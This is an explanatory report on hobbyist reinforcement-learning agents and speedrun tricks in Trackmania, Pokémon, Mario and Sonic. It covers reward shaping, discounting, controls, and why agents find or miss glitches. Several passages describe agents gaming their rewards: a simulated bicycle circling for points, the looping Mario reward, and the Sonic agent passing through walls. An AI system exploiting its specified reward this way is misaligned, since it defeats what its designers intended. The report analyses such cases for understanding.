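# Hobbyist reinforcement learning agents and speedrun routes in Trackmania, Pokémon and platform games

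## How an agent learns to play fast, and what counts as finding a shortcut

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game, or a set part of it, in the least time. Players post their times on public leaderboards, and in some games the best times are now close to the fastest possible. On 31 October 2026 a runner finished Super Mario Bros., a Nintendo game from 1985, in 4 minutes 54.299 seconds. *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (Velasco, 2026) reports that this was two frames slower than a perfect run. A frame is one still image of the game and lasts about a sixtieth of a second. For roughly a decade, hobbyists have also trained computer programs to play such games fast, mostly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Human runners know many tricks for these games. The programs have found some of them and missed many others,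 usually because of how someone set up the training.

A hobbyist project here is one in which a person or small open team, without the staff and computing budget of an industrial laboratory, trains an agent and publishes the result as a video, code or a paper. This definition is loose. Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a history of attempts at the racing game Trackmania written by amateurs with their own project, counted eight people or groups who had published self-driving programs by the start of 2024. Two researchers at Polytechnique Montréal made one of these programs, and a Dutch student wrote another for a bachelor's thesis. This report also includes open competitions, although universities or companies backed some of the entrants.

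### Speedruns, routes and tricks

The players of each game decide what counts as finishing it and which methods are fair. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes the usual categories. An "any%" run goes from a fixed start to a fixed end by any means the community allows, a "100%" run must complete every objective on the way, and a "Glitchless" run avoids anything the players have agreed to call a glitch.

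A route is the planned order of places, actions and tricks in a run. The standard any% route through Super Mario Bros. uses two hidden warp zones, so the runner plays only 8 of the 32 levels. In Trackmania the car has to pass checkpoints, and on some tracks the driver can choose their order. Groß and colleagues describe a player who treated choosing the order as a travelling-salesman problem, used a genetic algorithm to find good orders, test-drove the candidates by hand, and improved on the leaderboard times.

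Groß and colleagues call this kind of planning strategic routing, and distinguish it from operational routing, the choice of inputs frame by frame. A reinforcement learning agent works at the operational level, so any good route it follows is the result of many small choices of button. This matters a good deal in Pokémon, a role-playing game whose towns and tasks the player can take in a partly free order, but hardly at all in a Mario level with the exit at the far right, where moving right is nearly always progress.

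Super Mario Bros. also illustrates the different kinds of trick. Its warp zones, which the developers hid on purpose, are shortcuts, paths that skip part of the intended course without necessarily breaking the game's rules. The flagpole trick is a glitch, program behaviour that the designers did not intend and that a player can use. With careful positioning at the end of a level, the runner gets Mario inside the block under the flagpole, and the game skips the animation of the flag coming down, which saves about a third of a second. A movement technique is a hard sequence of inputs that moves the character or car faster. Mario gathers speed more quickly backwards than forwards, so runners begin one of the late levels with a precisely timed backward jump. The slides of Trackmania drivers are also movement techniques.

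A reward exploit is behaviour that collects reward without the progress that the agent's creator wanted to encourage. For instance, an agent that earns points for healing its Pokémon can repeatedly hurt and heal the same team. Shortcuts, glitches and movement techniques save time, whereas an exploit only has to raise the score its creator defined and may well waste time, so no human runner would bother with one.

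Groß and colleagues find no consensus among runners on what counts as a glitch. They follow Newman, who distinguishes pushing intended mechanics to the limit from exploiting bugs. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, the hero moves faster backwards than forwards. Walking backwards is not a glitch by Newman's distinction, but clipping, in which a character passes through a wall, is one. Mario's backward jump could arguably be classed as either, but the label matters little when the question is whether an agent found the trick.

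### How an agent learns

The agent is the program that plays, and the environment is the game. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation at every step, takes an action and gets back a reward, a number that rates how good or bad the current state is. The observation might be a screenshot or a few figures such as speed and position. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one training attempt, from a starting state to a reset.

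The program that connects an agent to a game can be quite small. *The Environment*, a page by a team that trained an agent to finish Pokémon Red, gives the code for a single step. The program sends a button press to an emulator (software that imitates the Game Boy), waits some frames for the press to take effect, and returns a new observation and a reward. A second function, the reset, prepares the next episode.

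The agent's aim is a large total of reward, with later reward usually counting for less. The total, or discounted return, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *RL Basics* gives two common ways to keep such a sum finite: end the episode after a fixed number of steps, or set γ below 1. The choice of γ also decides how far ahead reward still counts. For an agent that makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away has a weight of 0.37 and a reward thirty seconds away a weight of 0.05. At a full minute the weight is about 0.002, which is to say nothing.

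Several kinds of algorithm can learn from this. A value-based method estimates the total reward that would follow each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and related methods make the estimates with a neural network, and training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent actually received. Policy-based methods adjust the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that large updates risk undoing what the agent has already learned. *REACT* (2024) describes soft actor-critic (SAC) as a bridge between the value-based and policy-based approaches. SAC trains a policy and value estimates together and adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

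DQN and SAC store past play and can learn from the same moment many times. PPO usually uses each batch of play for a few updates and then discards it, so it has fewer chances to learn from a lucky move, which may matter for rare tricks.

### Reward shaping and its guarantee

The obvious way to reward speed is to take away a point at every step until the agent finishes. But an untrained agent almost never finishes, so its episodes all score equally badly and it has nothing to learn from. *The Environment* compares the problem to noughts and crosses on a 100 by 100 board, where a player might wait 5,000 moves to find out whether any of them was good. Creators therefore add rewards for intermediate progress, a technique called reward shaping.

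Shaping can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle agent that loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a move forward gains 2 and a move back still loses 1. The agent can then gain 1 point each time it goes forward and back, without limit, and never needs to reach the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

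Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be how far along the level Mario stands. Then add to every move from a state s to a state s′ the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With a bonus of this form, every policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the original reward, and the other way round. The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Discounted and added up over an episode, they come to

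[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change it. For the bicycle, with γ = 1, the rule subtracts 3 for every move in the wrong direction. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, the same as before shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the game, any other form of added bonus may make a worse policy look best.

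The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, which a home-trained agent is unlikely to reach. Two potentials with the same optimum can still lead a partly trained agent to behave quite differently. The guarantee also preserves only the optimum of the original reward, so if that reward doesn't measure finishing time, no choice of Φ will turn the result into a speedrun.

Most hobby rewards do not have this form. Some creators reward progress without subtracting anything for a retreat, as in the bicycle example. An exploration reward for reaching places not yet seen in the episode depends on the episode's history as well as the agent's current position, so no potential over positions can produce it. The same is true of a bonus for performing a particular technique. Even a reward that measures progress in both directions, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), lacks the factor γ, so at every step it adds an extra (1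 − γ)Φ(s′), a small reward for being far along the track whether or not the car is moving. But direct rewards are easy to write and often good enough. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of running on a simulated humanoid robot, observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simple direct shaping without the guarantee.

### What a trick needs in order to appear

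An agent is rewarded only for what it does, so random exploration must reach a trick before the agent can learn it. For the finished agent to use the trick, it must also earn more reward than the alternatives within the agent's horizon, and training must last long enough for the policy to retain it.

Suppose a trick needs ten exact inputs in a row on a controller with six buttons. An agent that presses one button at random each time has a 1 in 6¹⁰ chance per try, or 1 in 60,466,176. At one try a second, it would take an average of 700 days of play to succeed once, and there is a 37% chance that it would still have had no success by then. If the trick works only at one spot, which the agent passes every thirty seconds, the average rises to 57 years.

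This calculation is rough, and the real odds can be better or worse. Agents soon stop pressing buttons at random. One that picks each of the ten right inputs half the time will hit the whole sequence about once in 1,024 tries, and many tricks still work when the inputs are slightly off. But training also makes an agent less likely to try actions that have not yet earned a reward. If it now presses the right button only one time in a hundred at three of the ten points, the chance of getting those three right is already one in a million.

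An agent can also miss a shortcut because its reward horizon is too short. Groß and colleagues describe runs of Ocarina of Time that open with a detour to collect bombchus, moving explosives that many categories do not require, because the glitches they make possible save more time later than the detour takes. Suppose the detour loses an agent 2 points of reward now and earns it 10 points thirty seconds later. At ten decisions a second and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the later gain is worth only about half a point now, so the agent maximizes its discounted reward by skipping the bombchus, even though collecting them would make the run faster.

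An agent may also fail to retain what it discovers, because one success changes a large network only slightly and later updates can erase the change. Hard movement techniques are especially easy to lose because a clumsy attempt often scores worse than no attempt. Hall of Dreams gives this as the reason the Trackmania hobbyist Yosh had to reward a slide that the agent had almost certainly already performed by chance.

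### How much practice a home computer can give

The number of tries therefore matters a great deal, and how many a home computer can supply depends largely on the game. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SpeedrunBench*, treat a game as a deterministic environment in which each action, from a finite set, advances it by one frame, so a starting state and a list of inputs determine the entire run. An emulator can process the frames as fast as the computer allows, save the state at any point, and run in several copies at once. *The Environment* gives 25 hours as the average length of a first playthrough of Pokémon, and between 7 hours and a week as the training time for its agent.

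Trackmania is a PC game and needs no emulator, so whether training can run faster than real time depends on the version. Trackmania Nations Forever, from 2008, has a tool called TMInterface that speeds the game up, saves states and plays back inputs. According to Hall of Dreams, the Linesight project trained on that version for 80 hours at nine times normal speed, the equivalent of thirty days of driving. The newer Trackmania (2020) runs in real time. A programmer known as PedroAI trained a single agent on its maps for 169 days, which would have taken about 19 days at Linesight's speed. In the example of the ten inputs, a ninefold speed-up cuts the expected wait from 700 days to 78, and running ten copies of the game at that speed cuts it to about 8, which is short enough for a hobbyist project.

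An experiment by Fujinuma and colleagues nearly isolates the effect of more tries, though it used language models that edit a written list of inputs, so it is only loosely comparable to reinforcement learning. Each model received a slow recorded run of a level in SuperTux, an open-source platform game much like Mario, and had 200 turns to improve it. With one test result per turn, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortened the run from 9,498 frames to 9,428. When the same model had the same starting run and number of turns but could test up to 200 candidates within each turn, it reached 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record.

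### Four outcomes

Based on the record, any known trick falls into one of four categories for a given agent: the agent found it unaided, the creator taught it, the set-up ruled it out, or the outcome was not reported.

An agent found a trick unaided if it performs the trick and its creator did not demonstrate it, single it out for reward or write code for it. A general reward for progress does not count as help, although it steers the agent. The creator taught the trick if the agent learned it from a special reward, a demonstration or a starting point chosen to teach it. Teaching can also hold an agent back, because a demonstration supplies a route along with the trick. In the SuperTux experiment, with one verdict per turn, five models that had to build a run from nothing finished in 1,918 to 2,432 frames, while the same five finished in 8,412 to 9,428 frames when they started from the slow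 recording.

The set-up ruled out a trick if the agent could not have found it however long it trained. The agent may lack a necessary action. The fastest tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros., which its maker programmed input by input, involves holding left and right at the same time, so an agent without that pair in its list of actions can never copy it. An agent that can press a button only every several frames, like the one in Pokémon Red, cannot perform a trick that needs different inputs on neighbouring frames. Environment scripts, which perform part of the game for the agent, can also rule out tricks. The Pokémon Red team's program supplied unlimited money, so the agent could not discover a clever way to save money.

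"Not reported" means that the published account does not mention the trick, which may still have occurred. Nobody watches all of the hundreds of hours of training, and a video tends to show the best attempts. Some creators also publish very little. Hall of Dreams names three Trackmania projects that had reported progress but had released too little for anyone to tell what they had done or how far they had got. The list of known tricks is also incomplete. Kotaku covered a major glitch in Super Mario Bros., discovered after speedrunners had studied the game for decades, that lets a player feed custom code into the game through ordinary play. An agent could find a comparable trick overnight and lose it by morning, and its creator would have no reason to mention it.

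Claims that an agent found a trick unaided also need some caution. They often rest on the creator's word, and a creator who tuned the reward through dozens of failed versions may not remember, or think to mention, which changes were made with that trick in mind.

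## Super Mario agents rewarded for moving right

Nearly every level of the early Super Mario games ends at its right-hand edge, so an agent's creator can measure progress by Mario's horizontal position alone. Trackmania's roads wind, so creators there measure distance along a recorded drive instead. Most hobbyist Mario agents are rewarded for moving right, and many of them finish levels reliably. However, human runners' fast routes involve a lot of stopping, turning left and going down pipes.

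### MarI/O

In 2015 the software developer and Mario speedrunner SethBling released *MarI/O*, a script that trained neural networks to play Super Mario World. It uses neuroevolution, a relative of reinforcement learning that breeds a population of networks instead of adjusting a single one. Its variety of neuroevolution, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), evolves a network's wiring as well as the strength of its connections. Each of the 300 networks in a generation plays one run from the same saved state. The script then discards the lower-scoring half of every group of similar networks, and crosses and mutates the rest to produce the next generation.

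A network receives a grid of 13 by 13 tiles centred on Mario, with 1 for solid ground, −1 for an enemy and 0 for empty space. Every fifth frame it chooses which of eight buttons to hold. It gets no direct measure of Mario's speed, because SethBling disabled the lines of the script that would have read it. The score, or fitness, of a run is

fitness = x − t/2, plus 1,000 if Mario passes the finish

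where x is the furthest point to the right that Mario reached, in pixels, and t is the length of the run in frames. A second's delay therefore costs 30 points, about the width of two tiles. That is little beside the bonus for finishing, but the script ranks networks against each other, so among those that finish, a small saving of time can decide which ones breed.

MarI/O learned to finish one level of Super Mario World in about a day, according to Guarino's *Computer Goes From Super Mario Noob to Master in 24 Hours*. The script only loads one saved state, at the start of that level, so Guarino overstates the result by crediting the program with conquering the game.

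The script also ends a run when Mario stops making new progress. At the start it allows about 27 frames without progress, just under half a second, and ten seconds into the run it allows almost four seconds. This limit saves a lot of training time, but it also cuts off detours. In Super Mario Bros., which the script also supports, the first level has a pipe to an underground bonus room, from which Mario emerges about half a level further on. The fitness formula would reward all the distance skipped, but a network that entered the pipe six seconds into its run would have only about two and a half seconds to come out again, which is probably too little to cross the room.

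### A reward that many projects share

Many later projects use gym-super-mario-bros, a free package that connects the original Super Mario Bros. to standard reinforcement learning software. Kauten (2018), in *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, defines the reward at each step as

r = v + c + d

where v is the change in Mario's horizontal position in pixels, c is −1 for each tick of the game's clock, and d is −15 if Mario dies. The package then clips the sum to the range from −15 to 15.

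Apart from the clipping, v is the change in Mario's horizontal position at each step, so over a whole level the v terms add up to the distance from start to finish. In level 1-1 that distance is worth about 3,100 points at any speed. A faster run scores higher only because it loses fewer points to the clock, which takes away one point about two and a half times a second. An agent that finishes ten seconds sooner therefore gains about 25 points, less than 1% of the total.

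Discounting makes speed matter more. At 15 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, a point that arrives one second later is worth 14% less. This encourages the agent to keep running, but it also discourages any trick that begins with a pause.

In levels with loops, clipping can reward an agent for circling. The last level, 8-4, is a maze in which a wrong pipe takes Mario back to the beginning. Without clipping, v would subtract all the distance lost, but clipping limits the loss to 15 points, and the agent can then earn points for covering the same ground again. By Kauten's formula, an agent could therefore score more by circling until the clock ran out than by finding the exit, as in the bicycle exploit.

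### Which buttons, and how often

By default the package gives an agent all 256 combinations of the controller's eight buttons. It also includes three shorter lists of actions, and plangym, another package that uses the environment, reproduces them. The shortest has five actions: doing nothing, and moving right with or without the jump and run buttons. The middle list adds jumping on the spot and walking left. The longest adds moving left with the jump and run buttons, and pressing down or up alone. None of the three lists combines left with right, or down with jump.

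Some creators cut the controls further. PyTorch's Mario tutorial uses two actions, walking right and jumping right. Neither includes the run button, and walking is only three fifths as fast as running, according to *Super Mario Bros*, a guide in the knowledge base of the speedrun site Speed Demos Archive. An agent trained this way can finish the level but will never be fast. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) removed the left button from their version of level 1-1, arguing that no forward-moving policy needs it. This is reasonable for finishing the level, but several speedrun tricks require pressing left.

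Most projects also make the agent hold each action for several frames, a practice called frame skipping. An early version of Kauten's package held every action for four frames by default and offered separate versions without the skip. Frame skipping speeds up training and helps with long jumps, which require holding the button down. However, with a skip of four, the agent cannot press a button for fewer than four frames.

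### What the agents cleared

*Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm for Super Mario Bros* (vietnh1009, 2019) is one of the most complete hobby projects. It trains a separate agent for each level. According to the README, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for playing Super Mario Bros*, an earlier attempt with another algorithm, A3C, cleared only 9 of the 32 levels no matter how much its creator tuned it. PPO cleared 31, according to *Super-mario-bros-PPO-pytorch*, SourcePulse's summary of the project. It failed on 8-4, which SourcePulse attributes to the level requiring particular choices of path. The README's only remark on speed is that the A3C agent finished levels faster than its creator could.

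In July 2026, tsilva published *SuperMarioBros-Nes-v0 Level1-2 PPO*, a PPO agent that finished level 1-2 in 100 out of 100 attempts. It had trained for 4.5 million steps, or about 83 hours of play if each step lasted four frames, and the name of the training run suggests that it started from an already trained agent. The attempts were very likely all the same run, because the agent always chose its highest-probability action and its average reward was identical to its best, 3,148.45. Enemies in Super Mario Bros. behave the same way whenever the player reaches them on the same frame, so a memorized run is dependable. That is what a speedrunner would want, but the perfect score is weak evidence of how the agent would perform from a different start.

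A home computer can handle training on this scale. In *Mario Reinforcement Learning*, strcoder4007 (2024) completed 2.5 million steps in about ten hours on one consumer graphics card.

Ponnock and Ho ran a more controlled comparison of four algorithms, training each for 10,000 episodes. On a version of 1-1 with no enemies or blocks, their DQN agent reached the flag in only 10.6% of its last 500 episodes. After they added blocks, with 3 points for each question block and 1 for each brick, it reached the flag in 93.4%. Extra rewards can thus help an agent that would otherwise rarely finish the level, but they can also make it slower. With enemies added, the most reliable agent used a Monte Carlo method, which credits each action with all the reward that followed it in the episode. It won 94.9% of the time and hit about four bricks and five question blocks. Ponnock and Ho attribute its success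 to collecting these rewards instead of taking the most direct route.

### Warp zones and pipes

Warp zones save human runners more time than any other trick in the game, but an agent rewarded for moving right has almost no reason to use them. The usual any% route skips 24 levels. If those levels are about as long as 1-1, an agent that warps past them misses out on more than 70,000 points for distance. Heavy discounting of future rewards shrinks this loss, since a second of running earns the same in world 4 as in world 1. But the later worlds are harder, so an agent that warps will probably die sooner and earn less.

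Most hobby agents don't face this choice because they train on one level at a time. In MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario*, a version of the environment with several separate rewards, an episode ends when Mario dies or reaches the flag, so the agent gains nothing by skipping later levels.

The available buttons also limit an agent's route. Mario enters a warp pipe by standing on it and pressing down, but Kauten's two shorter action lists don't include the down button. If tsilva's "simple" action set is the same as Kauten's, the agent for level 1-2 could not have used the warp zone even if it had reached it. The agent's test counted any change of level as a success, and tsilva does not report which exit the agent took.

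Level 4-2 has a stranger version of the trick, known as the wrong warp. According to TASVideos, a site that collects tool-assisted runs, the game stores the destination of every pipe and vine on the screen in a single variable, which it updates as the screen scrolls. A hidden vine in 4-2 leads to a warp room. If Mario gets unusually far to the right of the screen, he can enter a later pipe before the variable changes and come out in the warp room. Runners get him there by jumping backwards into obstacles, which briefly stops the screen from scrolling while Mario keeps moving. An agent would need at least the longest button list to do this, and it would earn no reward for the bumps.

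Kauten's formula gives the agent little reward even for taking the ordinary bonus pipe in 1-1. It measures only changes in position and clips the large change when Mario emerges, so the agent gets at most 15 points for skipping half the level, compared with well over a thousand for running the same stretch.

### Wall jumps and clips

The wall jump is the easiest known glitch for these agents to find. When Mario runs into a wall, he can sink a pixel or so into it before the game pushes him out. While pushing him out, the game still checks for a solid block under his feet. If his feet are level with the boundary between two blocks, the check succeeds and he can jump off the wall. An agent only needs to run right and press jump at the correct moment, which even the shortest button list allows. Frame skipping makes the timing harder but not impossible.

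The wall jump's known use in the any% route is in 8-4, where it gives quicker access to a pipe and saves about 0.7 seconds, according to the SDA Knowledge Base. This would earn an agent only one or two points of clock reward, in a level that even vietnh1009's agent failed to clear. A wall jump out of a pit would earn far more, because the agent would survive and could still collect reward for the distance ahead. An agent could plausibly learn such a jump by accident, but none of the projects described here reports one.

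Agents are much less likely to learn to pass through walls. Video Game Canon's *Speedruner Completes Nearly Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros* describes a record run that went through a wall to reach the warp zone in 1-2. To get inside a wall, Mario has to jump into it and then steer away, which makes the game pull him in instead of pushing him out. According to TASVideos, the easiest way to start is with a one-frame jump. The shortest button list has no left button, the middle one has no left with jump, and a frame skip of four holds each press for four frames. Big Mario can get through walls more easily by ducking and jumping into a corner, but none of the three lists lets an agent press down and jump at once. An agent with the full controller and no frame skipping could do either, but it would have to find the sequence among 256 choices on every frame.

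An agent could not learn wall jumps or clips in Ponnock and Ho's version, however long it trained. They wrote the level from scratch, with a fixed jump and Mario's position recorded in whole tiles, so it lacks the code that makes those moves possible.

### The flagpole and the 21-frame rule

The flagpole glitch requires some of the most exact inputs in the game. In the forum thread *How do you do the flagpole glitch?*, a runner describes one method for level 1-1. The player lands on a particular stair without pressing the run button, holds right and run for two frames, jumps, and then presses left and jump on exact frames to enter the block under the pole. An agent that uses frame skipping can't do the two-frame hold, and only the longest action list includes pressing left and jump together.

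Even an agent with perfect control would have no reason to use the glitch, because the animation it skips begins only after Mario touches the pole, when a single-level episode is already over. Kauten's environment also hides cut-scenes from the agent. For the same reason, agents gain nothing from the much easier trick of touching the pole as high as possible, which gets Mario into the castle about 11 frames sooner.

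Those 11 frames help a human runner only because of how the game starts each level. Set Side B's *What and Why Are Super Mario Bros. Frame Rules?* traces the effect to a timer that counts in blocks of 21 frames and controls the black screen between levels. A new level can begin only when a block ends. Whether Mario finishes a level 1 frame or 20 frames into a block, the next level starts at the same moment. Time saved before the last level therefore counts only if it lets Mario finish a level in an earlier block. Kotaku reported that the runner Kosmicd12 became the first human to finish in under 4 minutes 56 seconds after adding a trick in 1-2 to save one block. A tool-assisted run on TASVideos was 45 frames faster than its predecessor. Two saved blocks accounted for 42 of those frames, and one of the blocks came from a better wall clip in 4-4.

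The agent's reward does not reflect this rule. An agent that trains on one level never reaches the black screen, and in the whole-game version the environment hides it. A human runner with frames to spare in a block can take a safer jump without losing time, but the agent cannot learn which of its frames affect the finishing time.

### Agents and searches that found a trick

The clearest case of a Mario agent finding a warp zone comes from a hobby project that rewarded its agent for reaching states it could not predict, an approach known as curiosity, instead of for moving right. The agent trained for up to 350 hours of game time on each level. It sometimes found the bonus room in 1-1 and, rarely, the warp zone in 1-2. In 4-2 it found a warp zone and the flag but apparently missed the vine, which leads to the warp room that speedrunners want. New rooms are hard to predict, so the agent had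 a reason to enter them, which most Mario agents lack. It could press left and jump together, but it held each action for 12 frames, far too long for a wall clip.

There is less evidence for other platform games. Students at Leiden University compared DQN, PPO and SAC on speedrunning the first level of Super Mario World, but the page for *Super Mario World TAS Agent (PPO weights)* doesn't list any times or tricks.

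*We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) reports a definite rediscovery of the spike jump in Celeste Classic, a small platform game with a large speedrunning community. Spikes in the game kill the player only if the player is moving towards them. In a spike jump, the player rises through the spikes from below, touches the floor to regain the ability to dash through the air, and jumps away. The researchers' program generated random lists of inputs, played each one in a training version of the game and scored the result. It performed a spike jump after a short series of runs.

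The program did not learn, since each list of inputs was random. It also started every attempt in a test level built around the spike jump, so it did not have to reach the right place or discover that the trick was worth doing. It managed the jump even though it added inputs only on every fifth frame, the same interval as MarI/O's. A coarse search can evidently find some glitches if it starts close to them.

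None of the agents described here has been documented performing a wall jump, a wall clip or the flagpole glitch in Super Mario Bros. Some Sonic agents, also trained mainly to move right, did learn to pass through walls.

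## Sonic agents in the OpenAI Retro Contest

In spring 2018 the AI company OpenAI held an open competition to build an agent that could play Sonic the Hedgehog, Sega's series of fast platform games, on levels it had never seen. Most Mario agents practise and are tested on the same level, so they can succeed by memorizing a run. OpenAI wanted to know whether an agent could apply what it had learned on other levels to a new one.

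### The rules

OpenAI announced the contest in a post, *Retro Contest* (2018), and ran it from 5 April to 5 June. It gave entrants a training set of known Sonic levels and let them train on anything else they liked. Entrants submitted their programs, which OpenAI ran on custom levels. An agent could keep learning during the test, but only for 1 million timesteps on each level, or about 18 hours of play.

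In its post on the results, OpenAI reported that 923 teams registered and 229 of them submitted a solution. During the contest, a public leaderboard showed scores on five rough levels that OpenAI had made in a level editor. Because entrants could watch videos of their agents on these levels and tune their programs to them, OpenAI used 11 new levels by skilled designers for the final test. It ran each of the top ten entries three times on every level.

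OpenAI's technical report *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the benchmark behind the contest, which consists of 58 levels from Sonic the Hedgehog, Sonic the Hedgehog 2 and Sonic 3 & Knuckles. A timestep lasts four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second. An episode ends when Sonic dies, when he passes a set point near the end of the level but before any boss fight, or after 4,500 timesteps, which is five minutes.

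The benchmark also delays each action by one frame with a probability of 0.25. Nichol and colleagues added this randomness because a fixed list of inputs can often beat a game that always responds the same way.

### Distance and the finishing bonus

The score for an episode is

score = 9,000 × (x − x₀)/(x₁ − x₀), plus 1,000 × (1 − t/4,500) if Sonic finishes

where x is Sonic's horizontal position when the episode ends, x₀ is where he started, x₁ is the finish, and t is the number of timesteps taken. The agent receives the first part step by step, as a gain for each move right and a loss for each move left. The second part comes all at once at the finish.

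Finishing ten seconds sooner earns 33 more points out of a possible 10,000, an even smaller share than in the usual Mario reward. Nichol and colleagues concede that an agent that discounts future rewards may be unable to use the bonus at all. With their discount factor of 0.99, a bonus thirty seconds away counts for about 1% of its value. As in Mario, discounting gives the agent some reason to hurry, but the contest mainly tested whether agents could reach the end.

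### The cost of turning back

Sonic's levels bend back on themselves more than Mario's. Nichol and colleagues trace a successful path through the start of Labyrinth Zone Act 2, in which Sonic runs right, has to go left for a while, and then turns right again. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to regain the score they had before the detour.

Without discounting, such a detour would not reduce the total reward, because Sonic regains on the way right whatever he lost on the way left. But discounting makes the early loss count for more than the later gain. Suppose an agent at a dead end has to run left for ten seconds, losing 2 points per timestep, and can then run right, gaining 2 points per timestep for as long as it likes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the run left has a present value of minus 156 points and all the running afterwards is worth only 44, so the agent does better to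 stand at the dead end and collect nothing.

Nichol and colleagues therefore changed the reward when training their own agents, so that an agent earned points only when Sonic got further right than he had yet been in that episode. In the example, running left now loses no points, the next ten seconds over old ground earn none, and the new ground beyond is worth about 10 points, so turning back is now slightly the better choice. The change also prevents an agent from earning points by running back and forth, as the bicycle agent could. A reward script by AurelianTactics does much the same and keeps the finishing bonus.

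Nichol and colleagues report a sizable improvement for one of their algorithms, but they note that the new reward still gives the agent no signal about when or how to turn back. The agent has to find the whole detour by chance, which in Labyrinth Zone takes 300 to 450 decisions without any reward.

An agent can also dither when it isn't penalized for moving backward. *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), an entrant's report, describes an agent that got past two spiked balls, went left again for no clear reason and then moved back and forth in front of them. The entrant suspected that it had learned to avoid the spikes. The reward may have contributed, because the agent would have earned nothing for crossing the same ground again until Sonic passed his furthest point.

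### How the agents scored

Nichol and colleagues tested several baseline agents on 11 of the original levels held back from training. Rainbow is an improved form of DQN. The "joint" agents first trained on the other 47 levels together. JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge) is a script that ignores the screen, tries simple runs and jumps, and replays its most successful attempts more and more often. The human scores come from four people who practised for two hours on the training levels and then played each test level for an hour.

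| Player | 11 held-back original levels | 11 custom levels in the contest final |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7,438 | not reported |
| Dharmaraja (contest winner) | not tested | 4,692 |
| Joint PPO | 3,128 | 4,070 |
| Joint Rainbow | 2,969 | 3,843 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 3,498 |
| JERK | 1,904 | not reported |
| PPO | 1,489 | not reported |

The two columns cover different levels, so the winner's score of 4,692 can't be compared directly with the human score of 7,438. On the original levels, though, humans clearly outscored the baselines, even though the agents had about 18 times as long on each level.

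The averages hide large differences between levels. On Green Hill Zone Act 2, joint PPO beat the humans by 8,769 points to 8,166. On Hydrocity Zone Act 1, both Rainbow agents ended all three of their runs at 867 points, so they were almost certainly stuck at the same obstacle. JERK reached 3,896 there by the end of training. Its script goes left for 70 timesteps whenever running right stops producing rewards, which may have got it past the obstacle.

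High scores also indicate how fast an agent was. Joint PPO averaged 9,878 on Green Hill Zone Act 3. If it finished every time, it took about 36 seconds to reach a point before the boss. A 2011 tool-assisted run on TASVideos completes the same level, including the boss, in under 31 seconds without using the game's most powerful glitch. The agent was quick but well short of a speedrunning standard, even though it had trained on this level.

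### The agent that slipped through walls

The evidence that a Sonic agent learned to pass through walls is a clip with a two-sentence caption in OpenAI's launch post. According to the caption, a policy trained with PPO learned to slip through a level's walls to move right and score higher. OpenAI does not name the level or the glitch. Because the clip accompanied the launch, the agent was probably OpenAI's own and not a contestant's.

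The story later gained details. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of programs that satisfied their stated objective in unintended ways, repeats the caption and credits OpenAI's post. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* adds that the walls were in the game's water zones and that the agent went through them to finish more quickly. The detail about water may come from the clip, but OpenAI's text gives no finishing time. The contest rewarded distance, but Kotaku describes the agent's goal as raising the in-game score, which comes from things like rings and defeated enemies.

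Speedrunners had known for years that Sonic could go through walls. Their most powerful method is the zip, which SDA Knowledge Base's *Sonic the Hedgehog/Game Mechanics and Glitches* explains as a side effect of how the game stops him at a wall. If the player presses left or right while Sonic is inside the wall, the game pushes him the opposite way. TASVideos puts the speed at 16 to 32 pixels per frame, compared with a normal top running speed of 6. By 2011 players had found zips in 13 of the first game's 19 levels, and some zips skipped almost the entire level.

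TASVideos' *Publication History of Sonic the Hedgehog* lists the standard tool-assisted run of 2017 at 14 minutes 13.87 seconds and the 2011 run that avoids zips at 17 minutes 36.58 seconds. Zips probably account for much of the nearly three-and-a-half-minute difference, although players also had six more years to improve the rest of the run.

The player has to hold left to zip right. An agent rewarded for moving right could still learn this, because the reward is immediate once Sonic is inside a wall. A single timestep of holding left would carry him 64 to 128 pixels forward, compared with 24 at a run. Getting into the wall is the harder part. OpenAI's agent may not have used a zip at all, since Sonic can also pass through a solid object between frames, without the game registering a collision, if he is moving fast enough. This kind of glitch was well known, but the caption is too brief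 to identify which trick the agent used.

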